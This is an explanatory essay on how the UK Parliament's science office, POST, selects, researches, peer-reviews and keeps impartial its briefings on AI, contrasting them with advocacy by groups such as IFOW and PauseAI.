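# How the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology researches and reviews its briefings on AI

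## What POST is and whom it serves

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is a small research service inside the UK Parliament. Its staff write impartial briefings on science, technology and social science for the elected MPs of the House of Commons and the unelected peers of the House of Lords. A growing number of these briefings concern artificial intelligence. Parliament is separate from the Government, which runs departments and public services and has the civil service to advise it on technical questions. POST exists to help MPs and peers, most of whom have no scientific training, understand such questions when they check the Government's work, pass laws and authorise spending.

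### How it began

MPs complained about the gap long before anyone did much about it. In a 1963 debate on communications satellites, the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked for a scientific secretariat for the Commons, whose staff would explain the latest information and leave opinions to members. Ledgerwood (2022), in *'Armed with the necessary background of knowledge'*, follows such complaints through the archives and finds that most of the pressure for change came from the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee. Despite its name, this is an informal club, dating from 1939, in which MPs and peers meet people from learned societies, universities and industry. In 1964 it set out to help members get information from scientists quickly and to give Parliament more control over science policy.

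The first progress was on control. In 1967 the Commons set up a select committee on science and technology, a formal committee of MPs with the power to call witnesses. In 1979 the Commons reorganised its committees so that each shadowed a government department. There was no science department, so the science committee was abolished until 1992. Without it, members turned back to the other aim. *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST)* (Mutebi, 2025), a set of slides by the office's lead for social sciences, lists some of the subjects on which members felt they lacked specialist help between the 1960s and the 1980s: private companies' use of lie detectors, chemical pollution that was killing off shellfish, and AIDS.

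The campaigners, led by the Conservative MP Ian Lloyd, took as their model the Office of Technology Assessment in Washington, which was founded in 1972 and wrote detailed reports on new technology for the US Congress. Lloyd and three colleagues visited it in March 1986 and concluded that a similar office would work at Westminster. Senior civil servants disagreed, and warned the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that such an office "would end up by acquiring its own political imperatives". Thatcher, a chemist by training, liked the idea but refused to pay for it. Michael Clark, another Conservative MP, later told the Commons that she took a cheque book out of her handbag, wrote a cheque for £100 and told the group to raise the rest themselves.

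A charitable trust set up in early 1988 gathered pledges of only £18,700 a year, according to Ledgerwood's figures. The smallest was £20 from one MP. The two largest, £5,000 each, came from the chemical company ICI and the oil company Esso, although POST was to brief Parliament on subjects such as pollution. POST opened in 1989 under Michael Norton, a former science attaché in Washington, and worked at first from the offices of the Royal Academy of Engineering. Its founders always meant it to become part of Parliament, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* compiled by EPTA, the European network of such offices.

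In 1991 a Commons committee acknowledged that members needed better scientific advice and ordered questionnaires to find out how many wanted POST's services (Hansard, 1991). Most replies were favourable, though some members worried that POST duplicated the work of the House of Commons Library. Parliament took over the funding on 1 April 1993. In *Parliamentary technology assessment in the UK*, Norton (1996) called this route unique because POST had used private money to show that it was useful before Parliament had to commit itself. Parliament made the funding permanent in 2001.

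### Size, place and customers

*The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, by POST's current head, Bennett (2026), is the fullest recent account of the office. POST serves both Houses of Parliament, although on the organisation chart it is part of the House of Commons Research and Information Team, alongside the Commons Library. It has 13 permanent staff, including eight who work on research and three who work on knowledge exchange (building links between Parliament and universities). Mutebi's slides list 16 people in September 2025, which may include temporary staff. The researchers work in four sections, none of them dedicated to AI: biological sciences and health, social sciences, energy and environment, and digital and physical sciences.

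POST's team of 13 can produce about 30 major briefings a year, largely because about 30 PhD students a year join as POST fellows for three months each, with outside funding. POST also helps to run a scheme that places eight senior academics, known as Thematic Research Leads, in Parliament for three days a week. One of them covers AI.

Bennett defines POST's primary customers as the members of both Houses, their staff and the teams of officials who work for Parliament. POST's *Editorial policy* is narrower, stating that the office "primarily supports the select committees of both Houses". The difference matters little in practice, since any member can suggest a subject or use a briefing, and committees are heavy users. Bennett counted 54 debates, committee reports and Library briefings that cited POST's research between January and July 2025. This undercounts its use, because members need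 not credit POST and much of their work happens in private meetings. Staff also answer confidential questions about their recent briefings and put members in touch with outside researchers. The briefings are free for anyone to read online.

POST covers a wider range of subjects than its name suggests. In a Commons debate on POST's future, the chair of the Northern Ireland committee said the committee had made "infrequent use" of POST because few scientific matters came before it (Hansard, 2000). POST's *What we do* now lists housing alongside health and computing, and in November 2026 the office published an article on whether targeted sanctions deter human rights abuses.

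### The Board

A Board of MPs, peers, outside experts and parliamentary officials advises POST. It meets about once a quarter to discuss which subjects to cover, and its members see drafts before publication. The national academies nominate the outside experts. The politicians are supposed to roughly reflect the balance of parties in Parliament, so that no party can steer the programme. POST's *About our board* lists five MPs (three Labour, one Conservative and one Liberal Democrat) and four peers. That is too few seats to match the balance closely, and the smaller parties in the Commons have none.

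Several of these members have a direct interest in AI. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, chairs the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee until autumn 2026. It had shared that name with a government department. The Government announced the department's abolition in July 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), and the same notice says the committee was preparing to question witnesses on what the break-up would mean for AI policy. The committee received more than 300 responses when it asked the public what it should investigate, and UK Parliament's *What should MPs put under the microscope* (2026) lists AI among the clearest themes. Adam Thompson (Labour) and George Freeman (Conservative) also sit on the committee, so three of the Board's five MPs are members. A fourth, Chris Curtis (Labour),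 chairs an all-party group on self-driving vehicles.

The Board can only advise. Under the editorial policy, POST's authors and its head choose the subjects and decide what goes into a briefing. The officials on the Board include the research directors of the Commons Library and of select committee scrutiny, who are well placed to notice when two teams are about to write the same paper.

### What POST publishes

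POST's main product is the POSTnote, a short review of research evidence set in its policy context. Each one normally takes 13 weeks to produce. The main text is limited to 3,600 words, and a summary at the front has to make sense by itself for members who read nothing else. Mutebi aims for briefings that anyone can read over a coffee and explain afterwards, which she admits is "really tough". The series reached number 783 on 27 November 2026, with a POSTnote on batteries.

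POSTbriefs are briefings outside that format. POST describes them on its research page as detailed briefings for more rapid research needs. *Research briefings, Insights, Debate Packs and more*, a w4mp guide for people who work for MPs, connects them with current affairs and the work of select committees. Rapid Responses are shorter articles on new research in fast-moving fields, and POST gives infectious disease as an example. According to w4mp, they appear within weeks of the research they describe. This speed is possible because they use only parts of the POSTnote method.

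Rapid Evidence Assessments involve a more thorough literature search, in which university researchers working with POST search academic databases comprehensively and summarise what they find. POST piloted the format in 2023. POST's *Rapid Evidence Assessments* places the format below a systematic review, in which researchers try to find and appraise all the relevant work on a question. It also warns readers not to rely on the assessments as advice.

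POST uses horizon scanning, by contrast, to find subjects before they become urgent. For its *Horizon Scan 2024*, the office asked parliamentary staff and experts at more than 60 universities and colleges what Parliament might have to deal with over the next two to five years. They suggested 2,903 topics. The organisers sorted these into 12 broad groups and used AI prompts, developed at the Open University, to cluster each group into ten themes. Parliamentary staff then checked the themes against the underlying evidence. The exercise produced more than 100 issues, many of which now have their own short article.

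### The Library, select committees and all-party groups

Outsiders easily confuse POST with three other sources of parliamentary reports. The most similar is the House of Commons Library, which is much bigger and works faster. Its director of research, Dickson (2025), said it had about 100 researchers, who answer more than 20,000 requests a year and publish or update about 50 briefings a month. It serves MPs and their staff, while peers have their own library. House of Commons Library's *Our values* describes a confidential service that covers fact-checking, policy analysis and help with constituents' questions. An MP who needs figures for a debate on AI tomorrow would ask the Library, but one who wants to know what researchers have established about a complicated use of AI, and can wait, would do better to send POST a proposal. POST's staff take questions only about their own recent publications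 and send the rest to the libraries because, as Bennett explains, such a small team cannot maintain expertise in everything.

Select committees are groups of MPs or peers from several parties who examine a department or a broad subject. They choose an inquiry, invite written evidence, question witnesses and publish a report with conclusions and recommendations, to which the Government has to respond. POST makes no recommendations, so a parliamentary report that calls for a new law on AI is not a POST report. Readers can still find the two hard to tell apart, because committees use facts and definitions from POST briefings to support their arguments. Bennett notes that committees sometimes quote POST directly in their recommendations to strengthen the case.

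All-party parliamentary groups are informal, cross-party groups of members with a shared interest, and have no official status in Parliament. One of them, the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, had about 120 parliamentarians and 210 outside organisations when Ledgerwood wrote. POST grew out of this committee, but its staff are parliamentary officials with a duty of impartiality, and the research service has no part in what all-party groups publish.

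### The problem it is meant to solve

Bennett relies on a systematic review to explain why Parliament needs an office like POST. In *Use of research evidence in legislatures*, Ouimet, Beaumier and colleagues (2023) looked for every empirical study, in English or French, of how legislators use research. They found 21, most of them from the United States. Some legislators used research to make a decision or to think a question through, but the most common use in these studies was symbolic or tactical, meaning that politicians used research to serve a strategic or political aim. In his summary of the review, *For what purposes is research evidence used in legislatures*, Ouimet (2023) finds this unsurprising in places built around adversarial debate.

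The review also collected reasons why good research fails to reach legislators. They are overloaded with information and short of time, and their staff may be unable to judge a study or translate it into plain language. Interest groups can respond quickly to what legislators need, sometimes with poor evidence. Legislators are more likely to take up research that is brief, clear and timely, and that comes from someone they already know and trust. Ouimet and colleagues suggested giving legislatures a "neutral strike force" to assess evidence rapidly. Bennett presents POST as part of the UK's version, alongside the two libraries and the committee specialists. He argues that members can trust impartial officials who work for Parliament, and that POST's staff know enough about both science and Parliament to pick out what matters and explain it briefly.

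Bennett runs the office he is describing, and a review of mostly American studies cannot show that POST succeeds, but British research supports the diagnosis. The University of Reading's *Expertise welcome in policy making but gaps between what academics are giving* (2020) reports on a study that POST took part in. The study found that lawmakers were keen to use research, but that academic work was hard to notice and often too specialised. *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* (2025) adds that peer review can delay a paper by months, and by then Parliament may have lost interest in the subject.

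Some of the review's findings are less favourable to POST. A trusted, neutral briefing does nothing to stop tactical use, and is probably more useful for that purpose than a lobbyist's leaflet. Ouimet also lists recommendations among the things that can help legislators to use research, but POST has chosen not to make them. The review favours suppliers who can answer quickly when an issue comes up, whereas Bennett gives three to six months as the usual time for a POST briefing, so a member with a vote next week will still have to ask the Library.

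## From choosing a topic to a first draft

### How POST picks a subject

A POSTnote starts as an entry on a longlist. MPs, peers, their staff, committee teams, POST's own staff and its Board can all propose subjects. According to Bennett, whose article is the most detailed account of the method, POST consults the other research teams in Parliament about every proposal, mainly to find out whether one of them is already working on it. It also asks whether the briefing would be useful more widely, for instance to a committee.

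Staff then rank the proposals on four criteria. They consider how far a briefing would help members to scrutinise the Government, represent their constituents and make law. They look at timing, because members need the briefing before an important development. They ask whether POST's method would add anything, which is more likely when the subject is complicated. Finally, they check whether either of the parliamentary libraries has published or planned something similar. The highest-ranked proposals go on a shortlist, which staff present to the Board for discussion and refinement. POST announces the agreed projects on its website soon afterwards.

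Accounts differ on how much say the Board has. In an older, undated description by EPTA, the Board maps out the programme, mostly from staff proposals. Under POST's current editorial policy, staff "sometimes" consult the Board. Bennett treats the Board's discussion as a routine step that takes place after staff have ranked the proposals.

"Future of artificial intelligence" was one of eight projects dated 28 July 2026 in *Future research*, POST's list of approved work. *New inquiry launched into support for jurors in England and Wales* (2026), Research and Innovation Portsmouth's reprint of notices from Parliament, includes the call for contributions. POST proposed to cover AI that improves itself, AI agents that plan and act with little supervision, and the possibility of systems that match or surpass people's abilities. It also asked what safeguards researchers and others were proposing.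 Contributors had until 18 September, and POST expected to publish in December. That left about 13 weeks after the deadline, the normal production time for a POSTnote, but the full process from approval to publication would take four or five months.

### The call for contributions

The public call usually stays open for six to eight weeks. The Knowledge Exchange Unit, the POST team that links Parliament with universities, promotes it to every UK higher education institution, and communications staff post it on social media.

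Contributors fill in an online form with their name, a link to a research profile, their expertise, anything they think POST should know about the subject, and links to relevant publications. POST uses the answers to find literature and to see who is working on the issue. Members of the public may respond, but POST accepts no personal or unpublished information, and directs people affected by an issue to their MP or to a select committee inquiry. Blog posts are acceptable, but an AI company could not use the form to send in unreleased test results. Submissions are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public body for information it holds, so they may not stay private.

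Some projects attract so many responses that POST sets strict word limits and has largely automated the process. It contacts only a few people afterwards, to ask for an interview, more information or a review of the draft. POST states in its guidance that it cannot name every contributor, but the 2025 call for a POSTnote on AI and employment, reprinted in Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *Select committees currently accepting written evidence (compiled 5 August 2025)* (2025), included a promise that all contributors would be acknowledged.

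### Weeks one to three: scope and reading

On most projects, a POST fellow (a PhD student on a 13-week placement) works with a supervisor from the permanent staff. They first settle the scope with colleagues in the Library and the committee teams, and sometimes with the member who suggested the subject, so that the briefing answers that member's questions. If the material is likely to be distressing or contentious, they plan how to handle it at this stage, for example by arranging extra help with communications.

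The scope can change during the work. In its call on AI and employment, POST proposed to examine which AI tools would shape future jobs, what kinds of jobs would be available, the implications for training and inequality, and what governments were doing or could do. The fellow who researched the topic at POST later described the work in *Not-Proteins in Parliament*, a post on BLOPIG, a blog by protein researchers at Oxford. By then it covered AI adoption, job creation and loss, and working conditions, which the call had not mentioned.

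The fellow and supervisor review the literature in the same three weeks. POST's Liaison Librarian runs a search before the fellow arrives, if they have time, and can also get individual paywalled articles. Contributions from the public call provide more material. The reading typically includes parliamentary reports, government publications, key academic papers, news articles and "grey literature" (reports that bodies such as charities, companies and think tanks publish themselves).

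According to Bennett, the review is meant to give the fellow and supervisor a basic understanding of the subject, a list of broad themes and some idea of whom to interview. It does not try to capture everything on the subject. In a systematic review, by contrast, researchers first fix the question and the rules for including studies. They then search databases using recorded terms, check every result against the rules and assess the quality of the studies that remain. Another team repeating the search should find much the same papers. The review of legislators' use of research that Bennett relies on was systematic.

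Nobody could repeat a POSTnote's search in that way, because the template has no section for search terms or reasons for excluding studies. Readers can follow up every reference, but they cannot tell whether the authors missed a paper with contrary findings. The main safeguard is that the authors show their work to people who know the field, first in interviews and later when reviewers read the draft. POST's Rapid Evidence Assessments are closer to the systematic model.

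### Weeks two to five: interviews

Fellows start interviewing people before they finish reading, and each has time for at most 15 interviews. If more people need to be heard, POST replaces some interviews with roundtables of people from similar organisations. Most conversations are online, which saves time and allows automatic transcription.

The interviewees include academics, public interest organisations, companies, civil servants, parliamentarians and any parliamentary researchers the team has not yet consulted. The fellow typically asks them about scope, definitions, the state of the evidence, and the policy and parliamentary issues that the briefing should address.

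Bennett gives two good reasons for interviewing people outside academia. Members need to see how research findings apply to policy, which academics alone cannot fully explain. POST also has to be impartial, so it needs to hear from people with different perspectives and political views. But Bennett lists six kinds of interviewee, so splitting 15 interviews evenly would allow only two or three of each. In a briefing on AI, two companies might then have to represent a whole industry, and the briefing would depend heavily on which two the fellow and supervisor chose.

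The interviews matter all the more because fellows rarely know the subject beforehand. POST assigns the topics, often from fields completely unfamiliar to the fellow. It expects fellows "to find the experts" and assess what they say in a balanced way, not to be experts themselves.

### The draft, due by week eight

The fellow and supervisor finish a first draft by the end of week eight. They agree the headings, and the supervisor also edits the text, writes parts of it and does further research where necessary. Both work from detailed guidance on the content and length of each part.

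| Part | Content | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Title | What the briefing is about | Up to 60 characters |
| Summary | The key facts, then usually a short paragraph on each main section, without jargon or references | 300–600 words |
| Introduction | Why the subject matters, what the briefing covers and which parts of the UK it applies to | 300 words |
| Background | Definitions, key statistics and the sources used most | 600 words |
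| Government and opposition policy | Relevant law and the parties' positions | 600 words |
| Key issues | Research evidence, data, case studies and stakeholders' opinions, with a heading for each issue | 2,100 words |
| Policy considerations | An optional table of factors to weigh when developing or judging a policy | Not set |
| References and contributors | All sources, and the main contributors who agree to be named | Not set |

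The four parts from the introduction to the key issues add up to exactly 3,600 words, the limit for the main text. Headings, tables, charts and the summary do not count towards this limit. A briefing with five key issues has about 420 words for each, or roughly a page. The authors therefore choose the issues most relevant to Parliament and can list the others as bullet points.

Bennett suggests possible headings for the key issues, including technical obstacles, gaps in regulation, safety, ethics, environmental effects, public opinion, economic benefits and the quality of the evidence. These headings are optional, so a briefing need not have a section on the quality of the evidence, even when the evidence is thin or disputed, although the authors can mention it elsewhere.

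### What is known about POSTbriefs

This method is for POSTnotes. Bennett does not describe how POST makes a POSTbrief, the format of its 2023 explainer on AI. Other descriptions of POSTbriefs are brief and do not quite match. POST's *Latest research* emphasises speed, whereas applicant guidance from the British Ecological Society (2024), which pays for one of the fellowships, lists POSTbriefs as background papers to support select committees. None of these accounts gives a timetable, word limit or number of interviews for a POSTbrief. It would be a mistake to assume that POST issued a public call or spoke to 15 people for a POSTbrief unless the briefing itself mentions it.

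### The fellows and who pays for them

The 30 or so fellows who come each year together do about seven and a half years of work, nearly as much as POST's eight permanent research staff do in a year. POST supervises the fellows and pays for their work travel, while outside bodies cover their living costs.

The fellowships have several funders. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, offers POST as one of several placements for PhD students it already supports. Learned societies pay for other fellowships, and the Royal Society of Chemistry is funding one in 2026–27. For a fellowship starting in 2024–25, the British Psychological Society's *Joint Postgraduate Award with the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* was worth up to £7,922.50, including travel and any relocation or care costs. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that helped to set up POST in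 1989, also runs a scheme that gives fellows subjects outside their PhD specialism.

Applicants for fellowships do not need experience of writing about policy, but they must submit a sample briefing. The fellow who worked on AI and employment wrote two pages about a bill on publicly owned energy, and had one interview with researchers from POST and from the Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. New fellows get an induction in parliamentary writing, research skills and Parliament's computer systems, and further training in written and spoken communication. The fellow's blog post describes talking to experts from government, universities, industry and charities as "a collaborative and exciting experience", and praises the supervisor. The fellow also sat in on a Board meeting at which staff proposed new POSTnotes. The post is positive and says little about what was difficult, and it was written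 partly to encourage other students to apply.

Parry (2021), in *Understanding the outcomes and impacts from PhD policy fellowship schemes*, reviewed the fellowships more formally. She found that they could change fellows' careers, and that fellows contributed significantly to Parliament's work and often went on to work there. Parry wrote the report for POST during an academic fellowship that POST hosted, and later took another job in Parliament, so she was not an outside reviewer. Her finding about recruitment is still plausible, and it means that Parliament gets some lasting benefit from three-month placements.

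### The Knowledge Exchange Unit and longer placements

Fellows supply labour more than expertise. POST relies for expertise on its Knowledge Exchange Unit, which dates from 2018. The unit's three staff help members and committees find researchers who know a subject. They also send out a weekly newsletter while Parliament is sitting, listing calls for evidence, jobs and fellowships. By Bennett's count, POST helped its customers reach outside experts more than 200 times in the first half of 2025. Some of these were quick consultations, and others involved writing research jointly.

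The unit also works with more experienced academics, called Parliamentary Academic Fellows, who come from universities to carry out projects requested by offices in Parliament. Fellowships vary in length and hours. One recent fellow studied working conditions for disabled MPs.

Thematic Research Leads stay longer and cover a whole policy area. They work for Parliament three days a week and can do much of this remotely. According to UK Parliament's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for the 2027* (2026), written for applicants to the next round, they are expected in Westminster only three days a month. Research leads help to plan committee inquiries, find witnesses, train staff and contribute to Library briefings. They must follow the same political impartiality rules as parliamentary staff and step back from any prominent campaigning.

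Varuna De Silva, a professor at Loughborough University, is the lead for AI and digital technology. He was a reader in machine intelligence when he took up the role in 2024, and he told the university that he wanted to be a bridge between academics, policymakers and research funders. Much of a research lead's work happens inside Parliament and is hard to trace, but POST's *Varuna De Silva* page lists two Rapid Responses under his name. The first, in June 2026, was about using AI to help organisations withstand cyberattacks. The second, in October, covered the threat quantum computers pose to encryption.

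De Silva wrote the June briefing with a POST fellow and a senior member of Parliament's research staff. POST thanks nine people for their help, all from universities or the National Edge AI Hub, a research centre for AI that runs on local devices such as phones instead of in data centres. Two of them are research leads in other subjects. The briefing has a section on edge AI, which also covers the technology's limits. There may be a good reason to include it, since edge AI can keep working when a network is down, but two of the nine come from the hub. The list names nobody from a cyber security company or a civil liberties group. A POSTnote would normally draw on a wider range of people.

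### What POST gains and what it depends on

Bennett argues that outside help allows POST to take on any subject, because its staff do not need deep technical knowledge of it, and to keep working when a staff position is vacant. This is an advantage for AI, because a team of 13 could not employ a specialist in each of medical AI, employment, cyber security and machine learning, but it can find people who know about each for a few months at a time.

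The drawback is that the knowledge tends to leave with the person who acquired it. Members can ask POST about its recent briefings, but the fellow who did the interviews may have gone back to a laboratory, leaving the supervisor to answer from memory and notes. Recruitment is also slow. Applications for the current UKRI round closed on 8 September 2026 and placements start from January 2027, according to Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *New opportunities for the research community to engage with Parliament* (2026). Security clearance usually takes six to twelve weeks. POST therefore cannot quickly hire a fellow in response to an important new AI model, and Bennett says the office is looking for ways to bring academics in faster.

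Outside funders also have some influence over what POST can do, even if they have no say in what it writes. The British Psychological Society, for example, pays for a fellow to work on psychology briefings. There is no evidence that such schemes distort POST's programme, and UKRI's funding covers a wide range of disciplines. But POST would struggle to produce 30 major briefings a year if several funders withdrew at once.

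The research leads depend on UKRI, which pays 80% of the full cost of each post, while the university pays the rest. In the next round, the full cost for most applicants is capped at £240,000 over two years, so a university could have to pay up to £48,000. The subjects also change with each round. The 2024 cohort began with eight leads, including one for climate and environment, but UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads* now lists seven, without a climate lead. The next round also has seven posts, still including one for AI. De Silva's cohort finishes in 2026 and the new one starts on 1 April 2027. Unless Parliament extends the current terms, it will have no research lead for AI for at least three months.

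## Review, impartiality and the contrast with advocacy

### From week eight to publication

The fellow and supervisor finish the draft at the end of week eight, and it goes first to two colleagues inside Parliament, from POST, the Library or a committee team. According to Bennett, they mainly check that it is impartial and that a non-specialist can follow it. The authors then make any changes and send the draft to external reviewers by week ten.

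The external reviewers include the POST Board, every contributor the draft mentions by name or institution, and the government department or regulator responsible for the subject. POST also sends the draft to other contributors, including academics, who represent different perspectives. It gives all reviewers ten working days and asks them to comment only on impartiality, accuracy and focus. A department can therefore point out that the draft misstates its policy, but it is not supposed to ask POST to describe the policy more favourably.

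If the draft goes out at the end of week 10, comments come back at the end of week 12, and the final check is in week 13. The Board alone includes nine politicians, so the authors could have a lot of comments to settle in a few days.

In the last week, the Head of POST checks the briefing against the office's editorial policy and discusses any media work with the authors. A professional editor also checks the style. POST then publishes the briefing online, displays printed copies in the libraries of both Houses and elsewhere in Parliament, and sends it to whoever suggested the subject.

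The authors and the Head make the final decisions on a briefing, so no reviewer has a veto. According to POST's editorial policy, a briefing might not reflect its reviewers' views. The policy covers everything POST publishes and says only that experts "may" review a briefing, so a Rapid Response may not have gone through all three rounds. Staff sometimes use AI tools to find information or refine a draft, but the policy commits POST to having people review all its work. Bennett mentions experiments with AI for reviewing interview notes and summarising longer briefings.

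### How this differs from peer review at a journal

POST describes its research as peer-reviewed, but its process differs from academic peer review. A journal editor normally sends a paper to two or three specialists who have no stake in it. In a double-blind system, the specialists and the authors don't know each other's identities. The specialists judge the method as well as the facts, and can advise the editor to reject the paper.

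POST's reviewers know whose briefing they are reading, and POST names those who agree to be named. Many have a stake in the subject. A government department wants its policy to look sensible, and a company or charity wants readers to take its evidence seriously. POST does not ask reviewers whether it should publish the briefing.

In both journal peer review and POST's review, the reviewers advise and someone else decides. At POST, the person weighing an objection to a paragraph may have written that paragraph, whereas a journal editor did not write the paper. The Head of POST is the closest to an independent editor, but formally reviews the briefing only in the final week.

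Reviewers with a stake in the subject have advantages. A department knows whether a consultation has closed, and a company knows whether its product works as the draft describes. An employers' body and a trade union each have a reason to catch claims that favour the other. This safeguard works only if POST has invited both, which readers can partly check from the list of contributors. Readers cannot see what anyone asked POST to change, because the POSTnote template has no place for reviewers' comments or replies to them.

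### The impartiality rules

All House of Commons staff must be impartial as a condition of employment, and must also be seen to be impartial. Bennett lists the techniques POST uses to achieve this. Authors should rely on the most robust evidence, draw on a broad range of sources and describe a range of relevant perspectives. They should avoid emotive language, and POST should offer no conclusions or recommendations of its own.

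POST stays impartial largely by attributing opinions to the people and groups who hold them. It can report that a trade union wants a new law, but it cannot recommend one itself. In an article on AI and work, for example, POST covers the use of AI to allocate work to office staff, monitor them and discipline them. It attributes concerns about dignity and mental health to the Trades Union Congress and the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work, "amongst others".

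The ban on conclusions makes most sense as a ban on POST's own verdicts about policy. It cannot cover every conclusion, because even saying that most studies agree is a conclusion about the evidence, and a briefing without such sentences would be little use. Even under this narrower reading, the optional table of policy considerations comes close to breaking the ban. For example, a table on AI at work that listed workers' wellbeing but left out employers' costs would favour one side without recommending anything.

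### IFOW and the briefing on AI and employment

POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (Money-Kyrle and Harris, 2025) covers how UK workplaces use AI and how it affects job opportunities and working conditions. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research institute, says that it contributed to the briefing, that the briefing cited its work, and that one of its research leads was an external reviewer. POST lets every contributor named in a draft review it, so it is normal for a contributor to also be a reviewer.

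IFOW lists three pieces of its work that the POSTnote used:

- IFOW's *Reframing Automation* (2023), which sorts the effects of automation into six types: displacement, creation, augmentation, intensification, telepresence and matching.
- Its Disruption Index, which showed that automation created more jobs in regions that were readier for AI.
- A survey of 5,000 UK workers, which found that AI made work more intense.

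Two of these are findings and the other is a way of classifying effects. None is a proposal for what the Government or employers should do.

IFOW is open in its publications about wanting change. In *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025), it describes itself as independent and says it develops "practical solutions" to promote wellbeing and prosperity. In a newsletter written when announcements on AI and employment law were due, IFOW said the coming autumn promised to be "a key time to steer the future of work". It wanted companies' use of AI and any regulation to be based on the best research, and spoke of turning its insight into action.

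This does not make IFOW's research weak. *AI and employee pay in the UK*, for example, is a policy briefing based on an article that IFOW researchers and academics published in the *British Journal of Industrial Relations*. Its subtitle includes the phrase "new evidence and implications". POST would use the evidence and could report the implications as IFOW's view, but would leave members to decide whether they agreed.

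Evidence can favour a position even when it comes without a recommendation. IFOW's director came up with the idea that automation needed "reframing", and the six types draw attention to the quality of work as well as job losses. An author who uses them also adopts some of that emphasis. But nothing suggests that IFOW prompted POST to add working conditions to the scope after the call for contributions, and it would have been odd for a briefing on AI at work to ignore them.

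IFOW knows better than anyone what it asked the 5,000 workers, so it can catch a misquoted figure, but it also has a stake in how its survey is presented. A survey can more easily show that people who work with AI report more intense work than that AI made the work more intense. IFOW has little reason to ask for the more cautious wording, so that job falls to the academics on the list or to the supervisor.

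The Labour MP Justin Madders told a select committee that IFOW also clerks the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work, according to a UK Parliament transcript. POST attributed concerns about AI managing office staff to this group. *The New Frontier*, the group's own report on AI at work, described a significant increase in the surveillance and management of workers by algorithm during the pandemic. Readers who see the group's name in a POST article may take it for a purely parliamentary voice, without knowing that a research institute provides its secretariat. They may need that information, as well as the attribution, to judge the group's views.

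### PauseAI's briefing for the AI safety debate

On 10 December 2025 MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second chamber for debates without votes. The campaign group PauseAI UK had proposed and helped organise the debate. It also sent a memo to all MPs beforehand and drafted some of the speeches, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post by the group's organiser. PauseAI wants a global pause on AI development, with an international agency to decide when developers can safely build more powerful systems.

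Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked two people from PauseAI and encouraged all MPs to read its briefing. He asked the Government for an AI bill and suggested a select committee for AI. He also cited a House of Commons Library briefing on the share of UK electricity that data centres consume, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), so his speech drew on both advocacy and impartial research. PauseAI's organiser believes that Mohamed and two other MPs, Ben Lake and Shockat Adam, used its notes. Adam did not adopt PauseAI's main demand, however. He told the debate that the question was not whether to halt AI's progress but how to make it safe.

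POST could not have done most of what PauseAI did, because its staff do not draft speeches for one side or lobby for amendments. Mohamed later tabled PauseAI's proposed amendment to a cyber security bill. PauseAI also had no duty to present the case against a pause, or to let an AI company and a government department comment on its memo first.

The organiser acknowledges in the post that PauseAI sometimes supports other regulations partly because doing so can increase its influence or credibility. An MP reading a campaign briefing therefore has to judge how much of it reflects the group's top priorities and how much is there to build support.

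Advocacy also has strengths. PauseAI, for example, takes a position that people can test. It argues that governments could enforce a pause because the supply chain for AI chips is highly concentrated, and a critic can investigate whether that is true and whether it would be enough. A POSTnote that sets out several positions and endorses none is harder to prove wrong, which is partly a weakness.

Campaigners are often quicker as well. PauseAI prepared its memo for a particular debate whose date it knew. POST was already asking for contributions to its briefing on AI and employment in early August 2025, about four months before it published the briefing. Campaigners also meet members in person. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, another campaign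 group. Just over a third were MPs, and she held eight further meetings for staff alone.

One of Parliament's researchers told Alpesh Maisuria, an education professor who studied their work, that charities and campaign groups often employ someone whose job is to know when parliamentary debates are. The same researcher found these groups' reports more "readable, legible" than academic papers. Another researcher said that think tanks, regulators and professional bodies were often the first place to look when a deadline was short.

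Campaigners also use impartial briefings, and an author who includes both sides cannot control which points they quote. PauseAI, in a message to the UK technology secretary, quotes a House of Lords Library briefing on how people might gradually stop overseeing AI properly. The quotation appears under a heading about a "growing consensus" that AI poses unacceptable risks of catastrophe. The House of Lords Library has also reported "disagreement among experts" about when, if ever, AI systems actively escaping control will become a significant risk.

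### False balance

The main objection to POST's rules is that they may produce false balance. An author who must describe a range of perspectives, and knows that people holding each of them will read the draft, may give a weak claim as much space as a strong one.

Maisuria's *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* raises this danger. He collected 47 survey responses and 19 interviews in 2024 from staff across the House of Commons research service. The sections he names belong to the Library, so his results may have little bearing on POST. The participants also volunteered, and people with strong views about academic research may have been more likely to take part.

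On politically partial sources, the survey sorted the answers of 23 people:

| How they handle such sources | People |
|---|---|
| Would not use academics with political viewpoints | 3 |
| Would use partial research, but balance it with opposing views and acknowledge the bias | 11 |
| Would consider impartiality, but did not say how it would affect their use of the research | 9 |

The most common answer, looking for an opposing source, is sensible when a question is open but can mislead when most of the evidence points one way. Maisuria warns against giving such a source equal weight just to appear balanced, and some of his participants knew about the problem. He did not examine finished briefings for false balance, so his study cannot show how often it happens.

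He also found that some staff preferred think tanks to academics because a think tank's politics are usually easier to identify. These staff do not have time to check whether an unfamiliar professor has an agenda. A rule meant to keep politics out of briefings can therefore lead researchers to use openly political sources.

POST's authors are supposed to use the most robust evidence, which should help prevent them from treating every view as equal. They can describe a view without giving it equal space. One of Maisuria's interviewees explained that an author can state what most people in the field think, then give the opposing view a sentence or two. Parliament's research handbook also tells staff to check that a source is authoritative, objective, relevant, timely and accurate. Maisuria thinks staff need more guidance on applying this test to academic work, especially when the author's interests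 are not obvious.

External review can help keep a briefing impartial, because academics can object when it gives a fringe claim the same weight as a well-supported one. But reviewers from interested groups can also appeal to impartiality to ask for more space for their views. With days left before publication, adding a sentence for each group is easier than explaining why one is wrong.

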